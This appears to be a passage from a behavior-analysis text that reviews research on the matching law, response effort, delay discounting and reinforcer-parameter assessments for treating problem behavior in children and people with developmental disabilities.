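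Very short blocks can miss one of the responses. Only the last minute of Maya's record contains both, so most one-minute blocks would give a ratio with a zero in it, and zero has no logarithm. Very long blocks can hide changes within a session. Robinson describes a 2007 experiment by John Borrero and others in which 25 undergraduates each talked with two people who agreed with them at planned rates. The students came closer to matching in the first five minutes than in the last five. The best block length probably depends on how often the behavior occurs, so two and a half minutes is a reasonable first choice for similar children, but not a standard.

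### When the adult produces the match

Reinforcement in everyday life depends partly on how often the person responds, so matching can appear excellent whatever the person does. Suppose Maya's father always attends to 80 percent of hits and 40 percent of taps. If she hits and taps 50 times each, hits earn 40 reinforcers and taps earn 20. If she later hits 10 times and taps 90 times, hits earn 8 and taps earn 36. Both times, the ratio of hits to taps is half the ratio of the reinforcers they earn.

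In general, if adults reinforce a fixed proportion p1 of one response and p2 of the other, then R1 = p1B1 and R2 = p2B2. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives:

B1/B2 = (p2/p1) × (R1/R2)

This has the same form as the generalized matching equation, with a sensitivity of exactly 1 and a bias of p2/p1. An analyst would report perfect sensitivity even if Maya chose by flipping a coin. The analyst would also report a twofold bias toward tapping, only because her father answers taps half as often as hits. Ziriax found the same problem with pigeons on ratio schedules.

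*The allocation of playing behavior of children in mainstream day care* (Caron, Forget and Rivard, 2017) shows how hard it is to rule this out. The study covered three typical children aged four and five during free play. An observer watched one child for five seconds, spent the next five recording what had happened, and repeated this for nine minutes. An interval counted as play if the child played at all, and otherwise as other behavior. Attention from the teacher or other children counted as a reinforcer if it came in the same interval.

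| Child | Sessions | Share of the session spent playing | Sensitivity | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloi | 27 | 68% | 0.88 | 94% |
| John | 19 | 68% | 0.67 | 73% |
| Math | 21 | 81% | 0.87 | 90% |

These are good fits for data recorded in a busy room. Caron and colleagues also found that the reinforcement ratios varied unpredictably from session to session. They suggest that researchers in natural settings may not need to wait for behavior to settle before analyzing it, which would help clinicians, who often can't wait.

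The recording method weakens this argument. Attention counted as reinforcement for play only if it came in an interval that included play, so a child who played more had more intervals in which play could earn attention. The two ratios were therefore likely to be related even if attention had no effect on the children. This automatic relationship would also appear from the first session, without any adjustment by the children.

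Caron and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They interviewed the teacher instead of running a functional analysis, and they cite St. Peter and colleagues' warning that matching analyses can give spurious results when no one has tested whether attention reinforces the child's behavior. For example, if Leo's teacher said his name every time he bit, the analysis could show a match even if attention did not reinforce the biting.

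The records are still useful because they show that Maya's father responds to hits sooner and for longer. To find out whether her choices follow from this, someone has to change what the responses earn.

### Experiments that set the rates

Borrero, Vollmer and colleagues (2010), in *Concurrent Reinforcement Schedules for Problem Behavior and Appropriate Behavior*, studied children whose problem behavior and appropriate behavior served the same function. They put both behaviors on concurrent variable-interval schedules and varied the relative rates of reinforcement, which meant deliberately reinforcing problem behavior for a time. The children's relative response rates approximated the relative reinforcement rates. The researchers then used extinction and DRA to reduce problem behavior and increase appropriate behavior.

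This is better evidence than any number of home observations that relative reinforcement affects how children divide their behavior between the two responses. VI schedules limit how much more a child can earn by responding faster, so the researchers, rather than the children, mostly controlled the reinforcement ratio. But the evidence is specific to VI schedules, and a parent who gives in to every third tantrum is using something closer to a ratio schedule.

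Borrero and colleagues also discuss how hard it is to define a reinforced response. If a child hits four times in three seconds and an adult then speaks to him, the adult may have reinforced one hit or a burst of four. Counting one reinforced response out of four makes it look as though hitting works a quarter of the time, while counting the burst as one response makes it look as though hitting always works. Either choice is defensible, but the clinician has to apply the same rule to requests, because children also repeat those.

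They also point out that getting behavior to settle is difficult. A clinic can't let a child injure himself for as many sessions as Herrnstein gave his pigeons, so clinical estimates of sensitivity and bias will probably be less certain than laboratory ones.

Researchers can study the same question more safely with schoolwork, because neither response does harm. In a 1994 study, Charles Mace, Nancy Neef, Shade and Mauro let three students choose between two stacks of math problems. Work on the richer stack earned reinforcement at two, six or twelve times the rate of the other, so strict matching predicts that it would get 67, 86 or 92 percent of their behavior. The students' choices did not follow these ratios at first, so the researchers had to add procedures that made the schedules easier to tell apart, such as a timer that signaled the intervals.

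The students may not have noticed which stack was richer, which would support Baum's suggestion that matching depends on being able to distinguish the alternatives. But once a timer is running, a student may be following the timer as much as the reinforcement. In either case, the study suggests that reinforcing requests six times as often as hitting may change little at first if the child can't tell the difference, and families don't usually have a timer to signal when asking will work. An adult can make the difference clearer by honoring every request at the start of treatment, as therapists already do.

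### Plans, counts and clocks

The reinforcement adults plan to deliver can differ greatly from what the responses earn. Suppose adults plan VI schedules averaging 30 seconds for requests and 60 seconds for hits, so that up to 120 reinforcers an hour are available for requests and 60 for hits. If the child asks only 20 times an hour and hits 200 times, with both responses spread randomly through the hour, requests earn about 17 reinforcers and hits about 46. Requests therefore earn about 27 percent of the reinforcers instead of the planned 67 percent.

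The child rarely encounters the better schedule because he rarely asks, so someone who compared his behavior with the plan would wrongly conclude that he was remarkably insensitive to reinforcement. The example also shows that reinforcement on a VI schedule still depends partly on behavior when one of the responses is rare. Adults also depart from plans by missing requests or reinforcing hits they meant to ignore. In the preschool sessions that Robinson analyzed, the experimenter used a vibrating timer to know when to give attention, but most parents have no such help.

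Counting also works badly for behavior that lasts. With one ten-minute tantrum and ten two-second requests, problem behavior is 9 percent of the responses but 97 percent of the time spent responding. Reed and Kaplan note that analysts can measure the time spent on each response and the duration of each reinforcer instead of counting them. This is usually the better choice for tantrums or leaving a task. Counts suit brief, separate acts such as hitting or handing over a card.

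Robinson's thesis used both, timing how long the boys were on and off task but counting acts of aggression. A scream or whine counted again every three seconds, so a long one counted more than a short one. The three-second interval is arbitrary, and a different one would change the totals. A clinician comparing records from before and after treatment should choose the units and the crediting rule before the first session and keep them throughout.

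## Making the alternative easier than the problem behavior

Clinicians often can't control what other people do after a child hits, but they choose which request to teach. In *The effects of response efficiency on functionally equivalent competing behaviors*, Horner and Day (1991) tested how much that choice matters. They taught people requests that earned the same reinforcer as their problem behavior, and then varied the efficiency of the request. They defined efficiency as the combined effect of physical effort, the number of requests needed for each reinforcer, and the wait before the reinforcer arrived.

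Three experiments each involved one person with severe intellectual disabilities and serious problem behavior. Each tested a different part of efficiency by comparing that person's behavior under two versions of a request.

| Experiment | Less efficient request | More efficient request |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Signing "I want to go, please" | Signing "break" |
| Number of requests | Three requests for each reinforcer | One request for each reinforcer |
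| Wait | About 20 seconds | About one second |

In the effort experiment, a boy used aggression to get out of difficult tasks. Signing the whole sentence also got him out of them, but he went on being aggressive. When the single sign was enough, he used it and his aggression fell to a low level. For the other two participants, problem behavior continued when they had to ask three times or wait 20 seconds, and dropped when one request worked or the wait was short.

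The effort of signing explains the boy's continued aggression better than a lack of communication does, because he knew how to sign the sentence and it worked. He had to produce several signs in order, with a hard task in front of him, to get something that one blow had long gotten him. The experiment on the number of requests is consistent with ratio schedules, under which a person should hit rather than ask if every hit works and only every third request does, however well they have learned to ask.

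A child who has been taught to make a request may still hit because the request takes too much work. An adult may conclude that the child needs more teaching, but more practice at the same request may not help much. A shorter request might help more, even if it is less polite.

Horner and Day's efficient requests worked better than the requests in the eleven hospital cases that Hagopian summarized. In those cases, problem behavior, which earned the same consequence as asking, increased on average. One possible reason is that a single sign takes clearly less work than an attack, while the hospital patients' requests may have been no easier than their problem behavior. If this guess is right, equal reinforcement can be enough when the request is much easier.

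### Shortening the request

These findings leave open whether effort matters only to people who are trying to escape work, for whom a laborious request adds to what they want to avoid. Richman and colleagues studied a child whose problem behavior was maintained by positive reinforcement rather than escape, as a functional analysis showed. He could also choose between responses of differing effort in the same session, whereas Horner and Day had mostly compared one period with another. Richman and colleagues concluded that effort "can be an important variable" in designing the training, and one child's data can support little more than that.

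Requests can also differ in the number of steps they involve. In *Differential impact of response effort within a response chain*, Buckley and Newchok (2005) worked with an autistic student who asked for things by exchanging pictures. They varied the number of separate actions the student had to complete before the exchange counted as a request. The student used the version with fewer actions more and showed less problem behavior with it.

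A single request can require a long chain of responses. *Teaching Topography and Selection Based Methods*, a set of training slides, compares two ways of asking for water. It counts one response for the manual sign and eleven for the picture version, in which the child finds a book, opens it, looks for the picture, moves it to a strip, adds a picture for "I want" and gives the strip to the listener.

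This count probably exaggerates the difference, since looking over a page is much less work than fetching a book from across the room. It also leaves out whether the listener understands the request. If a child's grandmother doesn't know the sign for water, the child may have to repeat it many times, while she could understand a picture immediately. A clinician who wants the easiest request therefore has to try possible requests with the people the child will ask.

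Ease also depends on what the person can already do. The slides cite studies from 2009 and 2010 in which people most often used the request they were most proficient at, and that request also reduced problem behavior the most. A child who already points fluently may find pointing easier than a sign that seems simpler. Proficiency could also have affected Horner and Day's first experiment, since a sentence is harder to remember and perform.

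### Making problem behavior harder

Adults can sometimes make problem behavior harder instead of making the alternative easier. Zhou, Goff and Iwata (2000), in *Effects of increased response effort on self-injury and object manipulation*, did this with four people who had profound developmental disabilities and injured themselves by mouthing their hands. All four mouthed their hands often even when no one responded, which suggested that the behavior produced its own reinforcer. The researchers made leisure items that each person liked freely available, but the participants kept mouthing their hands and made little use of the items.

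The participants then wore soft, flexible sleeves that made it harder to bend their elbows but still let them get their hands to their mouths. All four mouthed their hands less and handled the leisure items more. Making mouthing slightly harder was enough for a less preferred activity to compete with a more preferred one, even though the researchers had not improved the items or taken away the sensation of mouthing.

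Van Camp, Vollmer and Daniel (2001), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Stimulus Preference, Response Effort, and Stimulus Control*, give more detailed figures for Dennis, a 13-year-old autistic boy who put hot sauce, perfume and other dangerous substances in his eyes. The researchers used harmless baby shampoo instead in the therapy room. They kept an electronic keyboard he liked within reach and put the shampoo either within a meter of him or more than four meters away. The figures are percentages of ten-second intervals.

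| | Shampoo near | Shampoo far |
|---|---|---|
| Self-injury, keyboard available | 10.4% | 3.0% |
| Keyboard use | 18.2% | 78.8% |
| Self-injury, no keyboard | 8.3% | 5.5% |

Moving the shampoo away cut Dennis's self-injury by about 71 percent when the keyboard was in the room and by about 34 percent when it wasn't. By the end of the phase without the keyboard, he injured himself about as often at either distance. So extra effort seems to work better when the person has something else to do. When the shampoo was near, Dennis injured himself about as often with the keyboard as without it, so the keyboard did little by itself in this comparison.

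The therapist's presence, as well as the distance, discouraged Dennis from getting the shampoo. During these sessions she sat in the room and put the bottle back after each use. When she left, he was more likely to walk across the room and get it. In a later test with the shampoo far away and the keyboard available, self-injury occurred in 1.5 percent of intervals when she was present and 8.8 percent when she was not. The researchers eventually had her leave for longer and longer periods, up to 15 minutes, and self-injury stayed low but did not disappear.

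Problem behavior can also increase when the alternative takes more effort. In *An analysis of reinforcer substitutability using object manipulation and self-injury*, Shore, Iwata and colleagues (1997) worked with three people who could handle objects or injure themselves. When the objects took more effort to get, the participants handled them less and injured themselves more. A favorite toy on a high shelf may therefore compete poorly with problem behavior, even though an adult would say the child had access to it.

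Sleeves and weights could suppress everything a person does with their arms. In Zhou and colleagues' study, however, playing with objects increased, and Van Camp and colleagues cite earlier studies in which wrist weights and arm restraints reduced problem behavior without reducing appropriate play. These results on play are encouraging, but a sleeve that resists bending the elbow could still make it harder to eat, wash or sign "break". A clinician should measure those activities before calling the treatment harmless.

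In 1995 Patrick Friman and Alan Poling reviewed research on response effort in areas including problem behavior, littering and keeping medical appointments. They argued that effort deserved more attention, partly because its effects were strong and because the political restrictions on punishment and reinforcement procedures did not yet cover it. The second reason is troubling, because an oversight in the rules is no evidence that a procedure is acceptable. A device that makes a disabled person's arms harder to move resembles restraint, and the person wearing it may object as strongly as they would to restraint.

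Moving a bottle is much less intrusive, but adults can rarely do anything similar about hitting. Maya, for example, can always reach her father's arm. For aggression that gets attention or ends a lesson, shortening the request is usually more practical.

### Effort, number and time

Most of these experiments changed delay as well as effort. A longer request takes more time, so the reinforcer comes later, and the person may be avoiding the delay rather than the effort.

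| Change | Effort per response | Number of responses | Time to the reinforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full signed sentence instead of one sign | More | Same, if the sentence counts as one request | Longer |
| Three requests instead of one | Same | Three times as many | Longer |
| A 20-second wait | Same | Same | Longer |
| Sleeves that resist bending | More | Same | Possibly slightly longer |
| Shampoo across the room | More | Same | Longer |

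The change in every row adds at least a little delay. Horner and Day's delay comparison is therefore the least confounded of their three, and it shows that delay alone could lead a person to use problem behavior instead of a request. The other two are harder to interpret because delay may have caused part of their effect.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Variables Underlying Response Effort Manipulations*, Polick notes that responding overwhelmingly falls when it requires more force, as Friman and Poling's review found. But researchers had not settled whether the added force works as a punishment or merely delays the reinforcer by making each response take longer. The answer would affect treatment. If the delay matters, an adult could leave a picture exchange as long as it is and begin the break when the child reaches for the book, but if the effort itself matters, only a shorter exchange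 will help.

Laboratory researchers can separate these features more cleanly. In experiments with rats, researchers raised the force needed to press a lever from 0.25 to 2 newtons while holding the number of presses required for food at 15, then at 5, then at 1. The rats generally pressed more slowly as the force rose, whichever number was required. In *Concurrent second-order schedules*, Sealey, Sumpter and colleagues separated number from time by giving six hens two options made up of small units of work. Each unit required a set number of responses within a set time and one more response at the end, so the researchers could change either the number or the duration without changing the other.

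A clinician could test whether a child objects to asking three times or to the delay this causes by comparing three requests with one request followed by a wait of the same length. If problem behavior is equally common under both, the delay is probably the cause.

The measured effect of effort also depends on how researchers count responses. Pinkston argues that the drop in responding under higher force is partly a counting error, because the equipment ignores presses too weak to register. Counting those presses can remove the drop. The same error could occur in a clinic if observers recorded hand mouthing only when the hand reached the mouth. A person wearing sleeves might start the movement just as often but fail to finish it. This would protect his skin, but it wouldn't mean he had switched to another activity. Failed attempts probably don't explain all of Zhou and colleagues' result,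 because they would not produce the increase in object play.

Much behavior comes in bouts, such as a burst of head hits followed by a long pause. *Bouts, Pauses, and Units of Operant Performance*, a 2024 primer, suggests looking separately at the rate of responding within bouts and the rate at which bouts start, which a session total combines. If protective equipment slowed the hits within a bout, that would suggest it gets in the way of the movement. If the person started fewer bouts, that would suggest they are less inclined to begin hitting.

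Counts of requests can also mislead. A child who needs three requests for each break has to ask three times as often to get the same number of breaks, so an increase in requests may simply reflect the harder schedule. A safer measure is how many breaks came from requests and how many from problem behavior.

### What one person's data can establish

These studies have between one and four participants, but their designs partly make up for the small numbers. If aggression falls when the short request works, returns when only the long one works, and falls again when the short one works again, passing time or a better mood is unlikely to explain the pattern. Repeated changes like these can show that effort affects a particular person's behavior, which is what that person's clinician needs to know.

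Studies of a few people can't show how many others would respond the same way. *The Effects of Response Effort and Choice on Productivity* describes a person with profound intellectual disability whose selections at work depended on whether the arrangement of items was new, not on effort. Even one such case shows that effort doesn't always determine what a person chooses. A 2021 review by Shawler and colleagues found that making a response easier almost always increased wanted behavior, and that making one harder almost always reduced unwanted behavior. But I expect journals to publish successes more readily than failures, so "almost always" probably overstates how often these changes work in ordinary practice.

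Horner and Day's experiments also don't show whether effort, number of requests or delay matters most. Each feature was tested with a different person, and requiring three requests instead of one is not the same size of change as delaying reinforcement by 20 seconds instead of one. Finding which feature matters most to a child requires varying several of them with that child.

### Effort as a bias and as a price

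The matching equation usually accounts for effort in its bias term. In *The effects of different component response requirements in multiple and concurrent schedules*, Davison and colleagues (1978) gave pigeons a choice between pecking a key and pressing a lever. Both produced food at the same rate, but the birds preferred the key. A researcher would have predicted an even split from the food rates alone.

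Dennis's figures show how large the effect of a modest bias can be. With the shampoo near, the ratio of self-injury to keyboard use was 10.4 to 18.2, or about 0.57. With it far away, the ratio was 3.0 to 78.8, or about 0.04, a fifteenfold drop. The bias may have changed much less. Each act of self-injury presumably produced its own sensation, as each response would on a simple ratio schedule, and on such schedules even a small bias can shift choice substantially. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the equation predicts a fifteenfold change in behavior from a 1.7-fold change in bias. The calculation is rough, because no one can count sensations and the keyboard figures are shares of intervals, but it suggests why three or four meters could matter so much.

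Behavioral economists treat work as a cost instead. Unit price is the number of responses required for each unit of reinforcer:

Unit price = responses required / amount of reinforcer

A child who hands over one card for a 30-second break and a child who hands over three cards for a 90-second break pay the same price, one card per 30 seconds. In 1988 Steven Hursh and colleagues tested a fuller version with rats:

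Unit price = (responses required × effort per response) / (amount of reinforcer × probability of receiving it)

Researchers varied the number of lever presses rats had to make, the weight of the lever, the number of food pellets and the chance that a completed set of presses would produce them. The amount of food the rats ate followed a single curve when plotted against unit price (the effort required per unit of food), regardless of which of the four variables changed that price. Making the lever heavier therefore had the same effect on how much they ate as giving fewer pellets, if both raised the unit price equally.

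In Maya's record, six hits brought 80 seconds of attention, or about 13 seconds per hit. Under the 10-second rule, her four taps brought 10 seconds, or 2.5 seconds per tap. She therefore needed more than five times as many taps as hits to get the same amount of attention. If a tap and a hit take the same effort, her father could make tapping bring as much attention for the effort as hitting by giving each tap about 13 seconds on average. If a tap took twice the effort, he would need to give it about 27 seconds.

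In terms of either bias or unit price, better reinforcement can make up for extra work. Bias describes how a person divides behavior between two responses, while unit price also predicts how much of a reinforcer someone will work for when there is only one way to get it. As the unit price rises, the person eventually gives up some of the reinforcer. A child who has no problem behavior and finds it hard to request a break could therefore go without breaks, which an adult might mistake for contentment.

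The unit price formula doesn't account for delay. In Horner and Day's last experiment, the request took the same effort whether the wait was one second or 20, yet problem behavior was much more common with the longer wait. The formula also treats three short breaks as equal to one break three times as long. In a review of research on how learners prefer to arrange work and rewards, Ward-Horner reports that some choose to do more work for a later reward. A child who wants to watch a film might well do ten tasks for ten uninterrupted minutes but refuse to do one task at a time for one minute each.

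## Finding which feature of the payoff matters most to the person

An alternative can displace problem behavior even when its payoff is worse on one feature, because it is better on another. A child might wait half a minute for an iPad but not for a ball. Adults rarely control every feature, so a teacher who can't answer requests quickly needs to know whether a better or longer-lasting reinforcer would make up for the wait, which depends on the child.

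### Weighing a larger reinforcer against a wait

In 1987 James Mazur proposed a formula for how a reinforcer loses value as the delay before it grows:

V = A/(1 + kD)

V is the reinforcer's value at the moment of choice, A is its amount, D is the delay, and k is how steeply the person discounts delayed reinforcers. When there is no delay, V equals A. This relationship between value and delay is called hyperbolic discounting.

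*Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice* describes a test in which hungry rats choose between one immediate food pellet and four pellets after a delay of up to 60 seconds. The single pellet is always worth 1. The table shows what the four pellets would be worth to two imaginary rats.

| Delay to the four pellets | Value if k is 0.2 | Value if k is 0.05 |
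|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 seconds | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 seconds | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 40 seconds | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 60 seconds | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The two options have equal value when 4/(1 + kD) = 1, or at a delay of 3/k seconds. The first rat should therefore stop choosing the larger reward once its delay exceeds 15 seconds, and the second once it exceeds a minute.

Delaying the smaller reinforcer also changes the comparison. For the first rat, four pellets after 20 seconds are worth 0.8, less than one pellet now. If the single pellet came five seconds late, it would be worth only 0.5, less than the four pellets. For a child with the same k, waiting five seconds before giving a break after a bite would favor the request as much as doubling the length of the break the request earns. However, the child might bite again during those five seconds, which the formula doesn't include.

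### How well choice follows immediacy

The evidence that choice matches immediacy came from a 1967 experiment by Shin-Ho Chung and Richard Herrnstein. Pigeons pecked two keys on equal VI schedules, and the food came after a delay in darkness. The delay was fixed for one key and varied between 1 and 30 seconds for the other. Each key's share of the pecks roughly matched its share of the total immediacy. If the delays were 8 and 16 seconds, the key with the shorter delay should get about two thirds of the pecks.

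In 1978 Ben Williams and Edmund Fantino found that pigeons preferred the shorter of two delays more strongly when both delays were longer, even though the ratio between them stayed the same. Simple matching to immediacy predicts no change, because it depends only on that ratio. Hyperbolic discounting predicts the stronger preference. With a k of 0.2, the sooner reinforcer is worth 1.17 times the later one at delays of one and two seconds, and 1.67 times at ten and twenty. At very long delays the figure approaches 2, which simple matching predicts at all delays with this ratio. Simple matching is therefore a fair approximation for long delays, but it overstates the preference for the sooner reinforcer when delays are short.

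In *Local Effects of Delayed Food*, Davison and Baum (2007) varied delay and food rate together for five pigeons. The richer key supplied up to 27 times as much food as the other, and in one phase the two delays always added up to eight seconds. Changing the delays shifted choice toward the key with the shorter delay by a roughly constant proportion, whatever the food ratio. This result supports treating delay as another multiplier in the matching equation.

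Another of their results is harder to explain by discounting. After each food delivery, the pigeons briefly favored the key that had just produced it, more so when the other key had a longer delay. If food simply strengthened the response before it, by an amount that shrank with its own delay, the other key's delay shouldn't have mattered. Davison and Baum suggest that food guides behavior by signaling where more food is likely. So the hyperbola is useful for comparing two offers, but it probably doesn't fully explain how delayed reinforcers work.

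Delay can also matter more than reliability. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food*, the birds preferred an option where pecking shortened the wait over one where pecking made food more likely, even though the second was slightly more profitable.

### Students choosing between math problems

In a 1992 experiment, Nancy Neef and her colleagues compared the effects of reward quality and rate on students' choices between math problems. The rewards were nickels and program money, and the researchers sometimes gave the better reward less often than the other one. Kunnavatana, Bloom and colleagues (2018) report in *Manipulating Parameters of Reinforcement to Reduce Problem Behavior without Extinction* that two of the three students still did more of the problems that earned the better reward, so quality outweighed rate for them but not for the third student.

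A 1993 experiment by the same group added delay. *Development of a Reinforcer Dimension Sensitivity Assessment* (Brown, 2019) reports that one student's choices depended on how soon the reinforcer came, and another's on its quality. A prize on Friday might get the second student to work if it were good enough, but would probably do little for the first.

In 1994 Neef, Shade and Miller turned the method into a computer test and gave it to six students. The screen showed two math problems at a time, and a correct answer earned the reward offered on its side. To compare quality with delay, for example, one side offered a better reward later and the other a worse reward immediately. The researchers compared rate, quality, delay and effort in all six possible pairs. The students again differed in which features governed their choices.

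Effort is hard to separate from delay in such comparisons, as it was in Horner and Day's experiments. In *Refining the study of decision-making in animals*, researchers varied effort by making the animals rear up rather than respond more times, and the wait for a reward stayed about the same.

### Testing three people and treating them

Kunnavatana and colleagues wanted a version of Neef's test for people with problem behavior. The computer in Neef's test can't easily provide attention, and its math problems don't recreate the situations in which someone usually hits or screams. Testing the features on problem behavior itself would mean reinforcing it, so the researchers had each person use colored buttons, which no one had a history of pressing, to earn the same reinforcer that maintained their problem behavior.

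The participants were Rufus, who was 31 and had cerebral palsy and a visual impairment, Sabrina, an autistic woman of 24 with several psychiatric diagnoses, and Max, an autistic boy of ten. Their problem behavior, which included shouting abuse and, for two of them, aggression, got them preferred items and out of demands. The test covered only the items and compared an iPad with something less preferred, 90 seconds of the iPad with 15, and immediate with delayed access.

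Kunnavatana and colleagues found that Rufus responded only to quality. When the options differed in length of access or in delay, he kept choosing the card on his right, even when the researchers raised the longer access to 180 seconds and the delay to 20 seconds. They then offered him the iPad after 20 seconds or a set of picture cards immediately, and he chose the iPad wherever they put it, so he had understood the task. He was right-handed, so the card on his right may have been easier to touch.

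Sabrina responded to all three features, and Max did too once the longer access was 180 seconds. When the researchers made them choose between features, both chose quality over amount and over immediacy. Sabrina also chose 15 seconds of access immediately over 90 seconds after a delay of nearly five minutes. Max's choices between amount and immediacy were inconsistent.

The treatment then reinforced both problem behavior and a request. When both earned 90 seconds with the iPad, problem behavior increased in all three people and no one made a request. Next, both earned a less preferred item, for 90 seconds after a request and 15 seconds after problem behavior. Rufus and Max stopped problem behavior and Sabrina had only a few instances, but Rufus and Sabrina also stopped asking. In the last phase, a request earned the more preferred item and problem behavior earned the less preferred one, each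 for 30 seconds. All three asked more, and none had any problem behavior.

### Repeating the test

A practitioner could repeat the procedure in about six steps.

1. Use a functional analysis to find what reinforces the problem behavior, and use that reinforcer in the test.
2. Rank several items by offering choices between them. Kunnavatana and colleagues used one item that the person chose more than 80 percent of the time and another that they chose 10 to 30 percent of the time.
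3. Present two buttons of different colors and let the person try each three times, so that they experience what it produces.
4. Test one feature at a time in sessions of ten choices, and keep the other features equal. In the quality test, for example, both items come at once and stay for 30 seconds.
5. Swap what the two buttons produce. A person who is sensitive to the feature will follow the better consequence to the other button. If they stay with the same color or side, try a larger difference, and check with a feature that has already worked, as the researchers did with Rufus.
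6. Set the features that mattered against each other in pairs, and swap the buttons again.

MacNaul and colleagues improved on this by swapping the buttons' sides on every trial, which makes a side preference easier to detect. Before comparing features, they also looked for suitable values by lengthening one option in five-second steps until the child chose it ten times out of ten, and then doing the same with the delay. *Identifying Sensitivity to Reinforcer Parameters with Brief Parametric Analyses* (2024) evaluated a shorter procedure with three autistic people who did not tolerate delays.

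The buttons reduce the risk of problem behavior but don't remove it. Three of the four children in MacNaul and colleagues' study had more problem behavior when they chose a delayed option. Sabrina began choosing the immediate, less preferred item because, she said, it would get her home sooner. When the researchers gave her a token for each hour she stayed, she went back to choosing the iPad, which suggests that her choices of the immediate item had partly reflected how much she wanted to leave.

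### Rankings depend on the values tested

If a person chooses 15 seconds now over 90 seconds later, the choice shows only that this particular delay outweighed this particular difference in amount. It doesn't establish that the person cares more about immediacy than amount in general. MacNaul and colleagues' results show that a ranking can be misleading.

| Child | Immediate option | Delayed option | Option the child favored | Value of the delayed option if k is 0.13 |
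|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto | 5 seconds | 20 seconds, after 25 | Immediate | 4.7 |
| Dominick | 10 seconds | 35 seconds, after 40 | Immediate | 5.6 |
| Maggie | 5 seconds | 15 seconds, after 15 | Delayed | 5.1 |
| Leo | 5 seconds | 30 seconds, after 35 | Delayed | 5.4 |

With a single k of 0.13, the hyperbolic formula predicts all four children's choices, even though the usual interpretation is that Roberto and Dominick care more about immediacy and Maggie and Leo care more about amount. If Roberto had this k and the researchers had offered him Leo's options, he would have chosen the delayed one, as Leo did. The margins are narrow, and four choices can't establish whether the children discount delay equally or differently.

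The same problem affects the findings on quality. Quality outweighed the other features for most people in these studies, but the researchers had paired a favorite item with one the person rarely chose. People might not have chosen the favorite over a second favorite that came sooner.

A practitioner can still use a ranking to predict what will happen with the values tested, which may be all that treatment requires. If the teacher's usual wait is 25 seconds, she should test 25 seconds. She shouldn't assume the result will hold at five seconds or two minutes.

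### Whether the test predicts treatment

Kunnavatana and colleagues' treatment results agree with their test, because quality ranked first in both. But quality was also the last feature tested in treatment for all three people, so practice with the request might have contributed to that result. The amount phase used only less preferred items, and Rufus and Sabrina may have stopped asking because they didn't want those items, however long they could keep them. Brown raises another concern, which is that problem behavior fell to zero or nearly zero even when the researchers changed the feature that mattered least. Rufus and Max had no problem behavior in either treatment phase, so they never experienced what it would have earned them during treatment.

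MacNaul and colleagues compared the two kinds of treatment with their four children, and problem behavior fell in both, so they acknowledge that lengthy testing may be unnecessary. Roberto and Dominick did ask more often when the treatment changed their most influential feature, but the rate of asking isn't a fair measure because the conditions allowed different rates. In one condition, Dominick waited 40 seconds for a toy and kept it for 35, so he could make about 0.8 requests a minute if he asked once per turn. In the other, he got the toy immediately for ten seconds and could make six. Leo asked more often when the treatment changed his least influential feature, but that condition also removed his 35-second wait. The share of reinforcers that each child earned by asking would be a better measure.

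Morlino (2023), in *Comparison of Paramater Heirarchy Assessments with Arbitary and Clinically Relevant Behavior*, tested more directly whether choices made with buttons match choices made with problem behavior and requests. Three children chose between 15 seconds of a reinforcer now and 90 seconds of it after a 90-second delay. In one phase they chose by pressing one of two buttons, and in another by misbehaving or making a request. With the buttons, Aliyah and Carson strongly favored the immediate option. When they could ask or misbehave, they nearly always asked, whichever option asking earned. Travis was aggressive whichever option aggression earned, and Morlino stopped his test early because the aggression was getting worse.

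The rankings from the buttons did not match the results with real behavior for any of the three. Bias toward one response could explain this, since a request and a blow, unlike two buttons, take different amounts of effort and have different histories. Morlino had also just taught the children to ask in sessions where problem behavior earned nothing, which may have given Aliyah and Carson a strong preference for asking. Travis had probably earned reinforcers with aggression for years at home and at school. A button test may correctly measure how someone weighs delay against amount and still fail to predict treatment results, because it doesn't measure how strongly they already favor one response.

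### Stability and what remains untested

Preferences can change during the test. Travis first chose the immediate option on the buttons and later chose only the delayed one. Rufus seemed to tire of the iPad and tried to talk to the therapists while he had it, so they added blocks and a puzzle before treatment. None of the three children in Morlino's study consistently chose the item they were supposed to prefer, and Travis always chose the other one. *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities*, a review of work from 2017 to 2025, notes that the field has long relied on static measures of preference. It suggests adding measures of how much someone will work for an item as the effort required to get it increases, though researchers haven't yet established whether these measures identify reinforcers that last.

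Brown looked for the point at which a child would switch responses. At first, both responses immediately earned two minutes with the child's favorite toy. Brown then gradually made the payoff for the favored response worse. Three of six children switched, or stopped consistently favoring that response, when it earned a less preferred toy. Reducing the time with the toy had no such effect on any of the six, even when one response earned only ten seconds, and neither did delaying the toy for any of the four children tested with delays. Some of the delays may have been too short to matter, because Brown based them on the usual gap between a child's responses. For a child who responded very quickly, the longest delay would have been only eight seconds.

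Nearly all of this research used toys and other items as reinforcers. Attention remains largely untested, and we can learn little about escape alone from Leo's results because his better break included an iPad. These button tests also left out rate and effort, which Neef's tests included. Kunnavatana and colleagues ask whether several less influential features could together outweigh the most influential one, which would help when an adult can't change that one.

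MacNaul and colleagues suggest comparing treatments based on the test with treatments chosen without it. Until someone does this, a practitioner who can improve the reinforcement for requests in several ways at once probably has little reason to spend days on the button test. The test is more useful when only one or two features can change. Even then, the practitioner should check the result with the actual request, because the child may respond differently when hitting is the other option.

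## Treating problem behavior that still pays

Adults can't always stop reinforcing problem behavior, even when they know what reinforces it. If a child gouges his eyes to get attention, someone has to pull his hands away, and that contact is attention. If a strong teenager fights to get out of a lesson, his teacher may be unable to continue it. Athens and Vollmer gave reasons like these for their 2010 study, *An investigation of differential reinforcement of alternative behavior without extinction*, which looked for treatments that would work while problem behavior was still reinforced.

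Earlier attempts had often failed. Athens and Vollmer describe a 1993 study in which Wayne Fisher and others taught three people to make requests, without using extinction for problem behavior. The researchers aimed to cut problem behavior by 70 percent and met that goal with only one of the three. In 2001 McCord, Thomson and Iwata treated two people who injured themselves to avoid moving from one activity to another. Reinforcing an alternative behavior did little until the researchers added extinction and physically blocked the self-injury.

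Extinction often fell short too. In Hagopian's hospital cases, 11 of the 25 attempts with extinction reduced problem behavior by 90 percent, while none of the attempts without it did. A clinician who rules out extinction therefore still gives up something useful.
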